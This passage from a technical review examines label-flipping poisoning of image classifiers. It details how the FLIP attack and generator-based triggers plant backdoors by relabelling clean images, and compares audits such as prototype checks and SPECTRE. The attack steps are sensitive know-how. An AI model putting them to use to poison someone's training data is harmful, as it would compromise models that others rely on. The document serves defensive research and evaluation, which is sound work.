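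A short counting argument shows why to avoid the top of the loss ranking. Suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong and the owner keeps the share α of the examples with the highest scores. If the kept part is cleaner than a random one, then correctly labelled examples inside it make up more than α(1 − ε) of the dataset, and mislabelled examples outside it make up more than (1 − α)ε. Each of these correct examples scores above each of these mislabelled ones, so the correct label scores higher in more than α(1 − α) of all pairs of one correct and one wrong label. The AUROC, the chance that a wrong label outscores a correct one, must therefore be below 1 − α(1 − α), which is 0.8125 when the owner keeps a quarter of the data. With 25% high-norm flips, the losses of the small networks had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98, so the quarter with the highest losses could not be cleaner than a random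 quarter. The resulting subsets were 77% to 87% mislabelled.

With an AUROC that high, a rule that seeks out high-loss examples tends to select wrong labels, so a filter that avoids those examples should help. DivideMix reached 84.8% accuracy under these flips, ten points more than ordinary training. Keeping the quarter of examples with the highest r(1 − r) gave 85.9%, and adjusting the visits gave 84.5% in about a fifth of DivideMix's training time. The ordinary network reproduced 94% of the wrong labels, compared with 15% when the visits were adjusted.

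Training on cleaner labels does not always give higher accuracy. Horváth and colleagues used DivideMix's loss filter to pick a quarter of the data. Only about 0.05% of the labels in that quarter were wrong, but the images were mostly easy, and a model trained on them reached just 77.4% accuracy. Another quarter, with 3.6% wrong labels, gave 85.9%.

Set beside accidental errors, the chosen flips look surprisingly mild. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-10:

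| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Visits adjusted by rank variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| 25%, uniform | 77.7% | 87.0% |
| 25%, high-norm | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| 25%, volatile-margin | 76.2% | 87.4% |
| 40%, high-norm | 61.4% | 76.3% |
| 40%, human errors | 63.7% | 76.1% |

(For the last two rows, training began with a lower learning rate, which made little difference to the accuracy of runs that did not collapse.)

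With 25% of labels flipped, choosing which examples to flip lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.5 to 3 points compared with uniform noise. At 40%, high-norm flips left accuracy about two points lower than crowd workers' mistakes did. BadLabel is much more damaging. Even when stopped at the best epoch, ordinary training reached only 58.8% under BadLabel, compared with 77.0% under the human errors (up from 63.7% without early stopping), though the two results came from different networks.

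The difference probably comes from which examples the attacker picks and which wrong labels it assigns. High-norm flips fall on hard examples and spread their labels over nine wrong classes, so a network has no pattern to learn early and the losses on these examples stay high. BadLabel picks easy examples and gives them a shared wrong label. Older experiments on support vector machines are consistent with this explanation, since flips near the boundary were the least effective and flips far from it were close to the most effective.

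Horváth and colleagues restrict their claims to what they call loss-aligned corruption, in which a briefly trained network's loss ranks wrong labels above correct ones with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Flips that the network learns first produce the opposite ranking. The rank scores might still handle some of these flips, because they give low scores to examples that are easy for every network as well as those that are hard for every network, but the study did not include such flips.

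It also leaves out the most important attacker for a defence of this kind, one who has access to the three small networks or optimises the flips through their training. That attacker would want wrong labels with middling ranks that vary from one network to the next, as in the second row of the table of ranks. An attacker using volatile-margin flips targets roughly the right images, but doesn't optimise the wrong label or check how the owner's networks will rank it. At a flip rate of 50%, just outside the threat model, keeping the quarter with the most variable ranks did 5.7 points worse than keeping a random quarter.

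### Consistent errors without an attacker

Accidental errors that share a pattern are often harmful too, as we would expect if the pattern causes the harm. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 61.65% with random wrong labels to 33.39% with systematic ones. Its explanation, similar to the one for early learning, is that random errors largely cancel out but systematic ones don't.

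Structured errors are sometimes less harmful than random ones, though. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares labels that an AI model assigned to medical images with random flips at the same error rate. On tissue slides and skin lesions, the model's errors lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random flips did. On chest X-rays, with 28% of the labels wrong, training on the model's labels gave a score 0.03 to 0.04 higher than training on random flips. Structured errors can presumably preserve some useful information, for instance if they only confuse two diseases that look alike. An attacker would avoid errors like that, so the harm from accidental structured errors is only a rough guide to the harm from chosen flips.

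Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, looked in particular at Co-teaching and DivideMix. They degraded images with effects such as blur, snow and pixelation, had a group of four models label the degraded copies, and attached those labels to the clean originals. Severe degradation pulled many labels towards one class, with blur often producing "cat" and speckled noise producing "frog". Up to a noise rate of about 20%, both methods did about as well as they did on an existing benchmark whose errors came from imperfect models labelling clean images. At higher rates, the new labels exposed failures that the older benchmark had not.

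In Islam and colleagues' tests on the older benchmark, with only 11% of labels wrong, DivideMix scored 69.2%, against 84.4% for ordinary training and 85.6% for Co-teaching. DivideMix did far better elsewhere with much more noise. Islam and colleagues used 22,500 images in each condition, less than half the usual training set, and the method's settings may not have suited the smaller set. Their comparison between two kinds of noise is still useful, but a low DivideMix score in this benchmark isn't good evidence of the noise's effect.

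### Flips chosen again at every step

BadLabel and high-norm flips are fixed before the owner's training begins. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the attacker watches the model and chooses new flips at every step. The setting is distributed training, in which many workers compute updates on their own examples and a server combines the updates. The attacker controls a share k of the labels in each batch and may flip a share b of those, so the flip budget is a share kb of the batch.

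Let g_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. For an example x with correct label y, the attacker computes

gain = max_c (g_c · x) − (g_y · x)

and flips the labels with the largest gains, each to the class that achieves the maximum. The gain measures how far the flip turns the combined update away from the direction that correct labels would give. For a linear classifier, and a server that averages the updates, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other set of flips within the budget does better at that step. Unlike greedy search, it needs no extra training runs.

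On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, with a visible effect from a budget of about 5%. They also lowered accuracy when the server used either of two methods designed to resist bad workers: taking the median of the submitted values instead of the average, or dropping the largest and smallest 10% before averaging. Both methods protect against extreme updates, but an update computed from a real image with a permitted label doesn't look extreme. The harm came close to that of a well-known attack in which malicious workers forge the update itself.

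For the same flip budget, access to more of the examples often helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger fraction of a small share. An attacker who sees half of the examples and flips a tenth of those has more to choose from than one who sees a tenth and flips half, although both change 5% of the labels. Limiting how much of a dataset any one annotator sees may therefore protect it better than one would expect from the flip budget alone.

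Unlike someone who sells a finished dataset, this attacker can read the model's parameters throughout training and give the same image a different label each time it comes up. The models were small, either linear or two-layer, and the defences work on workers' updates, so the experiments don't show how well Co-teaching or DivideMix would resist flips adapted to the model during training.

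## Can flipped labels alone plant a backdoor?

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a trigger on some training photographs of trucks, for example, and labels them "deer", so the network learns to connect the trigger with that label. An attacker who can change only labels can't stamp the photographs, so there seems to be no trigger for the network to learn. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a widespread belief that backdoors require altered training images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still defines a poisoned training set as one with images containing a trigger inserted into it.

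Jha and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that labels are enough, with an attack called FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison).

### How clean photographs can teach a trigger

Ordinary photographs contain faint traces of many patterns, and the choice of labels can make a model respond to them. Suppose a linear model uses two features of each photograph: how truck-like its shape is, and how strongly it shows a striped trigger. A truck photograph stamped with the trigger scores 1 for stripes. Unstamped trucks score 0.1 or −0.1 by chance, and one scores exactly 0. All the trucks score 1 for shape.

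As in the early-learning example, each photograph changes the weights by (y − p) times its features, where y is 1 for "deer" and 0 for "truck", and p starts at 0.5.

| Training examples | Push on shape | Push on stripes |
|---|---|---|
| One stamped truck labelled "deer", one truck without stripes labelled "truck" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Five trucks at 0.1 labelled "deer", five at −0.1 labelled "truck" | 0 | 0.5 |
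| The same ten trucks, with five random ones labelled "deer" | 0 | 0 on average |

The model learns to associate stripes with deer from five well-chosen label flips, exactly as it would from one photograph stamped with stripes. If the flips are random, the traces of stripes in the photographs cancel out, and the model learns nothing about stripes.

In a deep network nobody can list the relevant features by hand, so FLIP searches for the flips in three stages.

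**Recording a backdoored model.** The attacker adds 5,000 stamped photographs of trucks, labelled "deer", to a private copy of the dataset and trains an ordinary backdoored model, called the expert, on that copy. They save the expert's weights about four times an epoch for 20 epochs. The victim never receives the expert or the stamped photographs.

**Finding labels that steer the same way.** Every clean photograph gets a soft label that the attacker can adjust. Starting from a saved set of expert weights, θ_k, the attacker takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own batch, stamped photographs included, and leads to the weights θ_{k+1}. The other replaces the stamped photographs with their clean versions, uses the adjustable labels, and leads to φ_{k+1}. The attacker then changes the labels to reduce

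‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end. Dividing by the size of the expert's step keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. If the ratio were zero at every step, training on clean photographs with these labels would reproduce the expert, including its backdoor. The match is never exact, but the attacker only has to calculate through one training step at a time instead of a whole training run.

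**Keeping the strongest flips.** An annotator can't hand in soft labels, so the attacker has to round them. Each photograph's score is the largest value its soft label gives to a wrong class minus the value it gives to the correct class, both taken before conversion to probabilities. The attacker flips the m photographs with the highest scores, each to its own highest-scoring wrong class. Dey and Islam point out that this rule doesn't confine the flips to trucks or the new labels to "deer". Most of the flips still relabel trucks as "deer" as a result of the search.

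Jha and colleagues estimate that one expert and one set of labels take a little under an hour on a single graphics processor.

### What choosing the photographs buys

The main test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network. The trigger was a sinusoidal pattern of faint stripes that changed each pixel by at most 6 levels out of 255. Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with an attacker who picks trucks at random and labels them "deer". Without any flips, clean accuracy was 92.4% and attack success was 0.1%.

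| Labels flipped | Random: clean accuracy | Random: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | – | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | – | – | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 91.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 16.2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 90.0% | 23.0% | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| 2,500 | 87.6% | 42.9% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83.0% | 94.9% | – | – |

With 500 flips, or 1% of the labels, an attacker who selects which labels to flip succeeds on 87.2% of truck images containing the trigger, while an attacker who flips labels at random succeeds on 7.7%. Clean accuracy is the same under both attacks. The random attacker must flip ten times as many labels to exceed 87%.

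That ratio makes random choice look better than it is. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so the last row relabels all of them. The model then classifies trucks as deer with or without the trigger, which isn't a backdoor.

The smaller random attacks look much the same. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them trucks, so if all the lost clean accuracy came from trucks, each point lost would mean misclassifying 10% of them. On that assumption, the accuracy lost to random flips corresponds to 7%, 14%, 23%, 47% and 94% of trucks as the number of flips rises from 500 to 5,000. The attack success rates are close to these, at 8%, 16%, 23%, 43% and 95%, so the trigger seems to contribute nothing.

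For FLIP with 500 flips, the same calculation gives about 7% of trucks, so roughly 80 of the 87 percentage points must come from the trigger. Choosing which photographs to relabel therefore creates the backdoor, and more random flips are no substitute.

The loss of clean accuracy falls mostly on the source class, the one the attacker wants misclassified. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) reports that FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points in the source class. An owner who checks accuracy class by class would have a better chance of noticing the attack.

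The striped-truck example suggests a simpler attack, which is to flip the labels of the trucks whose pixels most resemble the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried this, but 500 flips gave a success rate of only 9.2%. When the triggered image could come from any class except the target, this attack planted a backdoor, but it took 20,000 flips to reach 91.1% success, and clean accuracy fell to 56.5%. In that setting, FLIP reached 95.6% success with 1,500 flips and 90.1% clean accuracy.

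The attack therefore depends less on how similar a photograph looks to the trigger than on how the network processes both. Labels matched to an untrained expert did no better than random flips (5.9% at 500). Training the expert for a single epoch raised that to 66.1%.

Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 flips and got 99.7% for trucks and deer, and between 94% and 99% for three other pairs of classes.

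### Where the attack is weak

FLIP's success depends heavily on the trigger. A small black-and-white patch in each corner worked even better than the stripes, with 95.3% success from 300 flips. A trigger that recolours three pixels reached only 10.8% with 500 flips and 29.9% with 1,500. With 1,500 flips, clean accuracy also fell by 3.7 points, enough to misclassify 37% of trucks, so ordinary errors could account for all of the apparent success. When Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner instead of four, 1,500 flips gave 32.4% success, not much more than ordinary errors could produce in that test.

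Other networks are harder to attack than the ResNet-32, even when the attacker trains the expert on the right design:

| Victim's network | Expert's network | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 74.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 21.4% | 69.5% |
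| VGG-19 | ResNet-32 | 23.1% | 63.0% |
| Pretrained vision transformer, last layer only | ResNet-32 | 14.5% | 40.2% |

(ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are larger than ResNet-32, despite the numbers.)

The attack lost little strength here when the attacker guessed the wrong network, and against ResNet-18 the mismatched expert worked better than the matching one. The attack was weaker against the vision transformer in the last row, at 40.2%. That model had already learned its features from ImageNet, and the victim trained only the final layer on CIFAR-10, so the flips could change how the model weighs those features but not the features themselves. The result is still a partial backdoor rather than just confusion about trucks, since clean accuracy was 94.3%.

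Xu and colleagues found FLIP much more sensitive to the network's design. It reached 86.3% on a design similar to the expert's and 3.4% on a vision transformer, and they report that it failed on every other design they tried. They tested the harder version, in which triggered images come from every class but the target, and trained the victims with different settings. They were also presenting a rival attack. The results probably differ more because FLIP depends on the setting than because either study is wrong.

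Access to the data matters more than knowledge of the network. These are results for an attacker who sees, and can relabel, only a random part of the training set, with 1,500 flips:

| Share of the data the attacker sees | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 98.5% |

Ordinary errors could again explain the whole 20%. Xu and colleagues got a similar result, 20.4%, for an attacker with a tenth of the data. These results considerably weaken the crowdsourcing scenario, because one worker who labels a tenth of a dataset probably can't plant a backdoor with FLIP. A group would have to control closer to half of the labelling, even though it would change only 3% of the labels.

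### Through a teacher's soft labels

People had some reason to regard knowledge distillation as a cure for backdoors. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher model with an ordinary backdoor that worked on 99.9% of triggered images, then distilled it into a student using only clean images. In the student, the backdoor worked on 0.2% of triggered images. A backdoored teacher behaves normally on clean images, so the student doesn't learn the trigger from its outputs.

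A teacher built for the purpose can give different answers. Jha and colleagues' soft-label version, softFLIP, takes the labels from FLIP's second stage and skips the rounding. To make the attack less damaging to clean accuracy, the attacker can blend each label with the true one. For a ResNet-18 student and the sinusoidal trigger:

| Weight on the true label | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
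| 0 | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 93.9% | 33.6% |

With a weight of 0.8, softFLIP had an attack success rate of 86.1%, slightly above the 82.4% from 1,500 hard flips on the same network, and clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Rounding the blended labels to single classes cut the success rate to 57.3%, so much of the attack's effect depends on the small probabilities that rounding removes.

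The attacker has to work out these labels image by image, so they need to know at least some of the student's training photographs and supply a teacher that gives those labels for them. Jha and colleagues advise anyone distilling a shared model to take precautions such as SPECTRE, a defence that stopped FLIP in their tests.

### Triggers that the photographs already contain

FLIP searches for labels to fit a given trigger, while other label-only attacks start from a feature already present in some training images.

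The earliest of these attacks, *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), targets models that list every object in a picture. Its trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker changes the labels on training images that contain the combination, and the model learns to miss an object, report one that isn't there or mistake one for another whenever the combination appears. The attack needs no optimisation, but the attacker can't add the trigger to an arbitrary photograph by altering a few pixels. When each image has only one label, there are no combinations to use, so the attack reduces to relabelling random images from the source class, which is the random attack in the comparison above.

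*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* extends the idea to images that each have a single label. The attacker computes a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a 3 × 3 corner of every training image and relabels the 5% of images with the highest sums as the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained with these labels assigned that class to 90% of test images that naturally had high sums, but to only 48% of images that the attacker had slightly altered to have high sums.

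The 90% is also a problem for the attacker. If about 5% of ordinary images have the feature and the model misclassifies most of them, clean accuracy should fall by roughly four points even when nobody uses the backdoor. A rarer feature would reduce accuracy less, but it would also give the network fewer examples to learn from.

Xu and colleagues get around this by searching for a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. They train an image generator to make two versions of each photograph that look realistic, keep the same class and are easy to tell apart. In most datasets, the two versions differ in colour. The attacker relabels the real training images that most resemble one of the versions, and later uses the generator to make any photograph look more like that version.

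On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 98.5% of the time after relabelling 45 images, or 0.1% of those outside the target class. FLIP succeeded 12.4% of the time with 150 relabelled images, though in a different setup. With access to only a tenth of the data, the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time, so a single annotator is again a plausible attacker. In a test with 1% of the labels flipped, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time when the model was trained with DivideMix.

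An obvious feature chosen by hand works much less well than the one the generator found. Relabelling the darkest 1% of images gave 42.9%, compared with 100% for the generator's feature, and relabelling the darkest 0.1% gave under 3%.

This trigger is harder to apply than FLIP's, however. FLIP's is a fixed pattern that anyone can add to any picture, whereas this one requires running each photograph through the generator, along with its true class, and changes the whole image. The objects remain recognisable, at least to a network. One trained on the altered photographs with their correct labels reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for one trained on the originals.

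## Do label audits find the flips that plant a backdoor?

FLIP changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. Most of these flips are mistakes that a person looking at the image would see at once, such as a truck labelled "deer". An owner who wants to stop the backdoor before training has to find most of the flips, because 500 are enough for an attack that works 87% of the time. But an audit that deletes too many correctly labelled images also harms the model.

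Dey and Islam measured both effects by retraining. They applied FLIP with the striped trigger, ran an audit, deleted the images it flagged and trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest. Most of their results concern two attacks, one that makes the model classify trucks as deer and one that makes it classify dogs as cats. With no defence, the attacks succeeded on 99.7% and 94.7% of triggered images. Ordinary errors alone give rates of 0.1% and 6.1%, so no audit can be expected to push the rates much lower than that.

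### Two ways to score a label

The study's main audits compare images in a feature space, where each image is a list of numbers and similar images have similar lists. Dey and Islam scale every list f to length one, so the similarity of two images is the dot product f_i · f_j, which is at most 1.

The neighbour check takes the k images most similar to image i and counts how many carry a different label:

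d(i) = (number of the k nearest neighbours whose label differs from that of i) / k

With k = 20, a dog labelled "cat" scores 0.75 if 15 of its neighbours are labelled "dog" and 5 are labelled "cat". The owner deletes every image that scores above 0.5, that is, every image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours.

Before FLIP, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) used the idea to find ordinary label noise in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. They assume that an image and its nearest neighbours usually share a true class and are equally likely to be mislabelled. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) models errors that are spread at random, where a vote among neighbours fails only if a wrong label is the most common one among them. An attacker can choose which labels to flip so that this happens. In the earlier example where all 60 pugs are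 labelled "cat", a pug's 20 nearest neighbours are probably other pugs, so it scores zero.

The prototype audit compares each image with whole classes. It averages the features of all the images labelled c, scales the result to length one, and calls it the prototype μ_c. The score is

p(i) = (largest value of f_i · μ_c over all classes c) − f_i · μ_ỹ

where ỹ is the label that image i carries. If a dog labelled "cat" has a similarity of 0.8 to the "dog" prototype and 0.6 to the "cat" prototype, and no other class is closer, it scores 0.2. An image whose own label is already the best match scores zero.

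In the dog-to-cat attack, about 23% of the images labelled "cat" are flips, and they pull the "cat" prototype towards the dogs. Because flipped labels contaminate prototypes in this way, Dey and Islam's preferred version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its prototype, then recomputes the prototype from the rest. This audit would probably catch the pugs. The 940 other dogs determine the "dog" prototype, so the pugs would stand out as long as the features place them closer to other dogs than to cats.

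### The same check on different features

How well either score works depends heavily on where the features come from. Dey and Islam kept the labels and scoring rules fixed and changed only the feature space. One set of features came from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels, which is the layer older backdoor defences use. Another came from DINOv2, a public image model trained on images without labels. They kept it frozen, so it never trained on the labels under audit. As a control, they took features from a ResNet-32 trained on clean labels, which a real owner wouldn't have.

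For the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. On the frozen encoder's features it had 0.967, and on the clean-label network's 0.995. The AUPRC scores, where guessing gives 0.03, show the same pattern:

| Audit and attack | Poisoned model | Frozen encoder | Larger frozen encoder | Clean-label model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
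| Neighbour check, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Neighbour check, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Prototype audit, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Prototype audit, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The control shows that the poor features come from fitting the flipped labels, not from using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The same design trained on the same images gives nearly perfect scores when its labels are clean. To fit a dog labelled "cat", training has to move that dog's features towards those of the cats, and by the end its nearest neighbours are labelled "cat" too. Jha and colleagues had seen FLIP's images begin to merge with the target class in this way during training.

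Even on frozen features, the neighbour check caught only 67.7% of the flips. The attacker flipped 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs to "cat". If those were scattered at random and every dog's neighbours were other dogs, about 28% of the neighbours would be labelled "cat", and a flipped dog would score above 0.5 about 97% of the time.

Part of the reason is that the encoder represents some dogs much like cats. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that could be relabelled "cat" without scoring above 0.5, even with every other label correct. They found no trucks that could be relabelled "deer" in this way, and the check caught 91.3% of the truck-to-deer flips. Flips that lie close together also lower each other's scores, as with the pugs.

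### Confident learning and the loss filter

To compare audits fairly, Dey and Islam had each one delete the same number of images, 2,981 for the truck attack and 2,728 for the dog attack. That is about 6% of the data. All the audits in this table used the frozen encoder's features:

| Audit | Truck to deer: clean accuracy | Truck to deer: attack success | Dog to cat: clean accuracy | Dog to cat: attack success |
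|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 91.5% | 51.3% | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Neighbour check | 92.0% | 8.6% | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Prototype audit | 92.3% | 0.2% | 92.0% | 25.7% |

Confident learning roughly halved the success of the truck attack and lowered that of the dog attack by less than a third. Neither result would reassure an owner, even though the conditions were favourable, since the features came from a model that had never seen the flipped labels. Confident learning still trains a classifier on those features using the labels under audit, and the classifier can learn some of the attacker's pattern. A prototype is an average, so it is much less able to fit exceptions. This probably explains the gap between the two methods, though the study doesn't test it.

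The prototype audit stopped the truck attack and brought clean accuracy back to within half a point of a model trained on clean labels. It only weakened the dog-to-cat attack. Two further attacks, car to truck and cat to dog, still succeeded about 24% of the time after the audit, almost the same rate as dog to cat. In all three pairs, some images (72, 82 and 265) could change label without the neighbour check flagging them.

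That count hasn't been shown to predict where an audit will work. Dey and Islam found that 29 of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero, but they trained models for only one of those. Among the other three pairs they tested, a higher count didn't mean a more successful attack. Computing the count also requires clean labels, so an owner can't use it to screen a suspect dataset.

For loss-based filtering, Dey and Islam scored each image by its loss under the finished, poisoned model. They then worked out how many correctly labelled images each method would delete in order to catch 90% of the flips:

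| Method | Clean images lost, truck to deer | Clean images lost, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Prototype audit, frozen features | 69 | 2,082 |

In the dog attack, the loss filter would discard 61% of the correctly labelled images. But it ranked the flips better than the neighbour check did on the same model's features, with an AUPRC of 0.10 compared with 0.05, so the loss still contains a little information about which labels were hard to fit.

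This is a harsh test of loss filtering, because the network had trained for 200 epochs, which gave it plenty of time to memorise the flipped labels. Dey and Islam did not try filters such as Co-teaching and DivideMix, which act during training, when the losses should be more informative. Also, only a researcher can find the 90% mark, because finding it requires a list of the flips.

Choosing how many images to delete is a problem for the prototype audit. The comparison took its number of deletions from the neighbour check's 0.5 rule. A threshold of 0.5 on the untrimmed prototype audit's scores flagged only 61 images in the truck attack and 3 in the dog attack. An automatic rule that splits the scores into two groups did much better. It flagged 1,405 images in the truck attack and 1,630 in the dog attack, catching 88.3% and 70.8% of the flips.

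### When the better score gives the worse model

In the dog attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype audit (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after confident learning as after the prototype audit. Confident learning also had the higher AUROC for cars and trucks. Choosing an audit by AUROC would have led to the wrong choice for two of the four pairs.

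An AUROC of 0.959 means that, on average, about 2,000 of the 48,500 correct labels rank above a flip. At 0.951, the average is about 2,400. But an owner who deletes the 2,728 highest-ranked images only needs to know how many flips are among them, which is hard to tell from an average.

The prototype audit ranks most flips near the top of its list but cannot separate the rest from correct labels. About 92% of images score exactly zero because their label is already the best match, so a flip among them ties with some 46,000 others. AUROC counts each tie as half, so that flip scores as if more than 20,000 correct labels ranked above it. A hundred such flips would lower the AUROC by about 0.035, several times the gap between the two audits. This drop makes no difference to the owner, whose deletions would never have reached that far down the list.

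AUPRC does separate these two audits, with 0.73 for the prototype audit and 0.35 for confident learning, but it doesn't reliably predict attack success after retraining either. In the truck attack, the neighbour check and confident learning had similar AUPRCs (0.61 and 0.58), but attack success after retraining was 8.6% for one and 51.3% for the other.

Dey and Islam also report a variant of the neighbour check, based on how similar the neighbours are, that scored better than the original at detection but led to slightly worse models. The differences were about three points of attack success. Retraining the same defended dog model three times changed the results by about as much, so this example is weaker than the others.

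### What the remaining flips can do

An audit that catches 80% of the 1,500 flips leaves 300, and with only 300 flips, the truck attack by Jha and colleagues still succeeded 54.9% of the time. By the same estimate, catching 500 flips would barely reduce the attack's success, and the audit would have to catch 90% of all the flips to bring it down to 12.4%.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the 54.9% came from the 300 flips that FLIP scored highest, and the flips that an audit misses will be a different selection. Jha and colleagues found that flips chosen at random, or from the bottom of FLIP's ranking, made a much weaker attack than the top-scoring ones. If the audit catches flips regardless of their FLIP score, it will miss a mixture of strong and weak ones. The missed flips may also be ones that look natural, such as dogs that resemble cats, and it isn't clear how much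 those contribute to a backdoor.

The results from the retrained models give this some support. In the truck attack, about 130 flips remained after the neighbour check, and the attack success rate was 8.6%, slightly below the 12.4% for the best 150 flips. In the dog attack, about 485 flips remained and the success rate was 53.6%, compared with 87.2% for the best 500 flips in the truck attack, though part of that difference may come from the change of classes.

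Dey and Islam go further and argue that catching more flips stops helping at all past some point. Something like this is plausible because an attack may have more flips than it needs, and removing the surplus then changes little. Flips also differ in how much they contribute, so an audit can catch more of them and still miss the ones that matter. Deleting examples cannot remove the ordinary confusion between dogs and cats either.

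Their direct evidence is limited, however. It comes from a dog-to-cat experiment in which the attacker had adapted to the audit and the attack was already weak. One audit caught 28.4% of the flips, with attack success at 24.2%, and another caught 45.0%, with attack success at 22.2%. Those success rates are too close to separate with three training runs each. Deletion of any kind lowered attack success by only four or five points in that experiment, so a drop of two more points for a further 17% of the flips would fit a slow, steady decline about as well as a plateau.

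### What SPECTRE costs

Before this study, the best-known defence against FLIP was SPECTRE, which looks for poisoned examples using a model already trained on them. It builds on a simpler method from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). In that method, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and, for each label, finds the direction in which the features of the images with that label vary most. The defender then removes the images that lie furthest out along each direction and retrains on the rest.

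This method fails if the clean images vary more in some other direction. Suppose the features of real deer have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the flipped trucks are shifted by 5 in the narrow direction. The method measures the images along the wide direction, where the trucks seem ordinary.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first estimates the average and spread of the clean images, using statistics that a minority of bad examples can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the trucks are now centred five standard deviations from the deer, and the direction that separates them now has the most variation. Against an ordinary backdoor planted with 250 stamped images, the simpler method left attack success at 88%, and SPECTRE reduced it to 0.1%.

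Jha and colleagues tested three such defences against their own attack. With 1,500 flips and the striped trigger, attack success was 79.4% after the simpler spectral method, 86.3% after a method that splits each class into two clusters, and 1.7% after SPECTRE.

Dey and Islam got a similar result for trucks, with 1.0% attack success, and also counted the images deleted. Their version of SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class, or 10,000 images. The prototype audit deleted 2,981 and left attack success at 0.2%, and its model was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. In the dog attack, success was 51.3% after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and 24.3% (an average of three runs) after the prototype audit deleted 2,728. To catch at least 90% of the truck flips, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 clean images, while the prototype audit had to delete 69. The clustering and simpler spectral methods deleted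 no fewer clean images than SPECTRE.

That loss comes from removing images from every class, whereas Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to remove them from only one. It first identifies the class the attacker is targeting, then removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from that class, or 2,250 images if the owner assumed 1,500 flips. SPECTRE picked the right class in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time, although the attacks in those tests altered the images as well as the labels.

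Dey and Islam assume that no owner could know the target class. When they supplied it anyway, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the dog flips and removed 1,739 clean images, which is roughly as good as the prototype audit, which caught 90% and removed 2,082. So the figure of 8,555 probably overstates how many clean images SPECTRE removes when used as its designers intended. The owner still has to guess the number of flips.

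SPECTRE also takes more computing than the frozen-encoder audit. The owner must train one model to get the features and another on the cleaned data, which makes about two training runs. Running the images through DINOv2 took 8% as long as training, so the frozen-encoder audit and the final model together take 1.08 runs.

Using the frozen encoder's features doesn't help these older defences. Among images labelled "cat", the clustering method had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for a separate group within one class and doesn't compare labels. The poisoned model forms such a group when it learns the backdoor, but an encoder trained without the flipped labels wouldn't be expected to. Frozen features help only audits that compare an image's label with the labels of other images.

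### How far the results reach

The study uses one dataset, one network design and one flip budget. It also has only one working trigger, because the corner patch attack was too weak to test a defence. Deletion was the only remedy tried, so the results don't show whether correcting the suspect labels or giving them less weight would work better.

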